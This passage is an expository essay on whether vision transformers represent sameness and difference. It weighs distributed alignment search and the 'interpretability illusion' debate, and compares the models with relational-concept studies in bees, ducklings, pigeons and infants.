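The calculation depends on the invented similarities. If a difference in colour or shape alone lowered the similarity to 0.3, the rule would make no errors. The rule works perfectly only if the similarities of all "different" pairs are closer to one another than to the similarity of any "same" pair. A network that passed RMTS this way would therefore already have turned degrees of similarity into something close to two categories.

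The reversal experiment can't settle the question, because adding a vector could either switch a category or move a pair along a scale. A better test would measure where pairs that differ only in colour fall along the "same" direction at layer 5. These pairs should be close to the other "different" pairs if the network has formed a category, or between those pairs and the identical ones if it has kept a scale.

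### Can the search create the variable it finds?

The evidence about colour and shape codes depends on distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions that change the network's answer in a predicted way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find directions that change the answer even though the network doesn't normally use them.

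They illustrate the problem with a small network that copies its input to its output. It turns an input x into three hidden values and calculates

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is "disconnected". The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is "dormant".

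Suppose the base input is 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5). A researcher replaces the base's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the source's. This changes h₁ + h₂ to 5, while h₁ − h₂ and h₃ both stay at 1. The new hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The edit activates h₂ using information from h₁ and leaves h₃ unchanged, yet the output is what we would expect if the researcher had found where the network stores its input.

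Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave something to", where the right completion is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction that carries the order of the names, searching both the hidden units of a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each edit removed. A figure above 100 means the model preferred the wrong name, on average, after the edit. The second column gives the results for the same edit without the part of the direction that the following weights cancel.

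| Where the researchers searched | Preference removed | Without the cancelled part | Edits that changed the model's answer to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer | 46.7 | 13.5 | 4.2 |
| Residual stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 74.8 |

Most of the effect of editing the feed-forward direction depended on a part of that direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing all the hidden units of that layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so editing one direction had an effect that replacing the whole layer did not. The residual-stream direction passed the same check.

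A search in a feed-forward layer can use many disconnected directions, which the layer's output weights cancel out. In GPT-2 Small, these weights map 3,072 hidden values to 768, so they cancel out at least 2,304 independent directions. Makelov and colleagues argue that searches in the residual stream are less prone to this problem. Lepori and colleagues knew of the dispute and searched the residual stream for this reason.

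### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for these cases. They think the cases reflect how networks spread information over many units, and they argue that the test for illusions would also reject correct explanations.

Their example is the copying network, where h₃ is plainly the right place to edit. They remove the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that the output weights cancel out, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2). Repeating the edit with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction seems to be an illusion.

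This result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define their edits with vectors of length one. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the edited hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) passes too, because the same step reduces it to a vector on the same line. We therefore can't use the copying network to tell whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

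The evidence from GPT-2 is better, and the two groups' measurements nearly agree. Wu and colleagues changed the answer as predicted in about 70 per cent of cases when they edited the residual stream, and in 4 per cent when they edited the feed-forward layer. They interpret the 4 per cent as finding nothing, because GPT-2 solves the task more than 90 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure of preference by arguing that several components may contribute to the answer, and that three edits that each removed half the preference would together change it.

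Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. They recommend learning each direction from many examples and testing it on others.

Lepori and colleagues mostly followed this advice. But their test images contained the same 16 colours and 16 shapes as the images used to learn the edits, so the results don't show whether an edit learned from 12 colours would work for the other four.

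### How flexible an alignment may be

DAS limits its search to rotating the internal state and choosing which axes to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this limit, researchers can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. Their main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that edits to a layer can produce every possible output.

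The proof works by allowing an arbitrarily complicated translation between the network's state and the algorithm's variables, so the translation itself can do the computing that researchers want to attribute to the network.

One of their experiments is close to RMTS. The input contains four vectors of four numbers each, and the network must calculate

y = (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

Sutter and colleagues trained a small multi-layer perceptron to do this almost perfectly, then looked inside it for the two intermediate judgements of whether each bracket is true or false. When they used rotations, edits to these judgements worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers. When they used a flexible non-linear translation instead, the edits worked almost perfectly in every layer.

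The non-linear translation also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about sameness. High accuracy with the same translation on a transformer would therefore be weak evidence that the transformer represents "same" and "different".

Testing on new data is only a partial safeguard, because the random network reached 80 per cent on new examples. In an experiment on the name task, a non-linear translation failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. New values of the variable may therefore be a stricter test than new examples with familiar values, which is a good reason to test the colour edits on unseen colours.

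The proof doesn't apply to the rotations that Lepori and colleagues used. Their search also found clearer colour and shape codes in CLIP and DINOv2 than in the other networks, so its results depend on the network. But Sutter and colleagues point out that methods of this kind have sometimes beaten chance on random networks. Running the search on an untrained transformer would show how much of its success comes from the method.

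Restricting the search to rotations is practical, and some evidence supports it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no one has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have been found to do so. The finding about language models may not extend to vision transformers.

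*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps more flexible than rotations can link unrelated features and make them look like the variable researchers are searching for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The study also found that rotations can miss meaningful representations in tasks that need more flexible maps. The weaker colour and shape codes in DINO and MAE could therefore reflect the limits of the search as well as the networks.

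### What the controls exclude

Lepori and colleagues ran a control in which the colour or shape came from the wrong source object. This rules out edits that push the network towards one answer regardless of content, but not the problem in the copying network. The misleading edit there also depends on its source, since a source input of 5 produces an output of 5 and an input of 7 produces 7. Repeating the colour edits without the parts of each direction that later layers ignore would be a more direct check.

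Even so, a dormant route is less plausible for colour than for the order of two names, which needs only a two-way switch. A colour route would have to carry codes for 16 colours in a form that later layers could match against the other object's unedited colour.

The objection also applies less to the experiment with new codes, because the researchers overwrote both objects. Even if DAS had found a dormant route, the later layers would still have had to treat two equal codes as a match and two unequal ones as a mismatch. That would still be evidence of a general comparison, though the codes might not be the ones the network normally uses for colour. But the new codes were made by adding two familiar ones, which can't produce a property that none of the training colours have. The experiment therefore tested new combinations of directions that the training colours already cover.

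The RMTS reversal doesn't use DAS; its directions come from a linear probe. The probe's training didn't reward changes in the network's final answer, so it created no pressure towards dormant directions. The reversal is therefore the strongest internal evidence for an abstract variable, at least for pairs drawn from the 256 objects.

### What the images leave untested

The edits rely on objects that line up with the patches. In ordinary images, a patch may contain parts of two objects, and their codes could mix before the network compares them.

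The rendered objects don't line up with the patches, yet in the CLIP transformer, attention within objects, between objects and to the background peaked at the same layers as in the flat images. This gives some reassurance because it suggests a similar order of processing. However, DINOv2 showed a similar sequence while performing at chance, and the researchers didn't edit any colour or shape codes in these images.

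A more serious limitation is that there are only 256 objects, but tests with new shapes and colours show that the network did more than memorise the matching pairs. After training on all 256, the CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches scored 95.8 per cent on the same-different task and 90.5 per cent on RMTS when every shape and colour was new.

Those are good results, but they measure only the network's answers. Adding the "same" direction learned from coloured shapes to the network's representation of a pair of squiggles would test the internal variable more directly. If the final RMTS answer reversed, the network would be using one representation of sameness for very different objects. If it didn't, the network might have separate representations for different kinds of object, or might not represent the squiggles well enough to compare them.

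### The tests used on animals

Researchers who study animals must rule out similar alternatives. Giurfa, Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect*, trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee passed a sample at the entrance, then chose between two arms, one of which showed the sample again. Bees that had learned to choose the matching colour also chose the matching pattern when tested with black-and-white gratings. Others transferred the rule from smells to colours.

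The bees transferred the relation from smells to colours, a larger change than any in the transformer experiments, where every test used images. But their task was easier in one respect, because a bee could compare the two arms and choose the one more like the sample. It didn't need a threshold for how similar two things must be to count as "same".

A bee might not need to represent the relation. Nerve cells often respond less strongly to something they have just responded to. If the sample weakens a bee's response to the matching arm, the bee could learn to fly towards whichever arm produces the weaker response. This rule would work for new colours, patterns and smells without any code for "same". A bee rewarded for choosing the non-matching arm could learn to fly towards whichever arm produces the stronger response.

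In *Ducklings Imprint on the Relational Concept of "Same or Different"*, Martinho and Kacelnik (2016) showed newly hatched ducklings two moving objects at once, which either matched or differed in shape or colour. When the ducklings later chose between two new pairs, they tended to follow the one with the familiar relation, although they had received no reward for doing so.

The objects in the second test were new, so the ducklings could not have relied on recognising a particular shape or colour. They might still have learned how varied a pair looks, since two matching objects look less varied than two different ones.

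Research on pigeons gives that alternative some support. Young and Wasserman (1997), in *Entropy Detection by Pigeons*, used arrays of 16 small pictures. After learning to distinguish arrays of identical pictures from arrays in which every picture was different, the pigeons saw mixtures of repeated and unique pictures. Their choices followed the variability of the array, which the researchers measured as entropy:

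H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the array taken up by picture i. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, and 16 different ones have 4 bits. If eight of the 16 pictures are identical and the other eight are all different, the entropy is 2.5 bits. Two different pictures have an entropy of only 1 bit, so a pigeon that had learned a threshold of 2 bits from large arrays would classify them as "same".

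A transformer that learned its threshold from squiggles can misjudge rectangles in much the same way. But the quantities differ, because entropy depends on how many pictures repeat and not on how similar two different pictures are, while the transformer's errors depend strongly on that similarity.

Tartaglini and colleagues cite research in which infants under a year old generalised the relation from fewer than ten examples, while their own networks trained on 6,400 images. The infants already had months of visual experience, so their learning is more like fine-tuning a network than training one from scratch.

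### A concept of "same" may be enough

Hochmann (2021), in *Asymmetry in the Complexity of Same and Different Representations*, argues that "same" is simpler to represent than "different". Many animals and infants may pass tests that require choosing a match or a mismatch with a concept of "same" alone, by looking for sameness in the first case and avoiding it in the second.

The two directions that Lepori and colleagues found are compatible with a single variable that is high for "same" and low otherwise. Standard training for a two-class probe like theirs changes the two sets of weights by equal and opposite amounts, so if both sets start at zero, the "different" direction is exactly the reverse of the "same" direction.

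RMTS can't distinguish these possibilities, because a network can solve the task with one two-valued variable for each pair. That variable is still abstract if it works for all objects. But the success of both edits doesn't show that the transformer has separate concepts of "same" and "different".

### What each field can test that the other cannot

Animal researchers can control what their subjects have learned before a test. A duckling hatched in a laboratory may never have seen a matching pair before the experiment. But Lepori and colleagues point out that the training data of pretrained networks is opaque, which makes it hard to tell generalisation from memory. Some of CLIP's pretraining images and captions must have shown or described matching objects.

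Researchers can control everything a network learns from by training it from scratch, as Gupta and colleagues did with their CNNs. So far, though, the networks with the broadest transfer have all had extensive pretraining. A duckling's brain does not start out blank either, since evolution may have supplied part of its ability to tell same from different.

The advantage of networks is that researchers can change their internal states precisely. They can write the same new code into a network's representations of two objects, leave the rest of the image's representation unchanged, and observe the answer. They can then restore the network and repeat the test thousands of times without it learning from the repetitions. No one can yet write a chosen colour code into a bee's or duckling's representation of two objects.

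Researchers could also show a transformer arrays of 16 objects to test whether it responds to how varied the objects are, as pigeons do, or to a particular matching pair. They could approximate a duckling's limited experience by pretraining a transformer on images without matching objects and captions without words such as "same" or "different". If the transformer then learned the relation from squiggles and transferred it to photographs, examples of sameness in pretraining could not explain its success.
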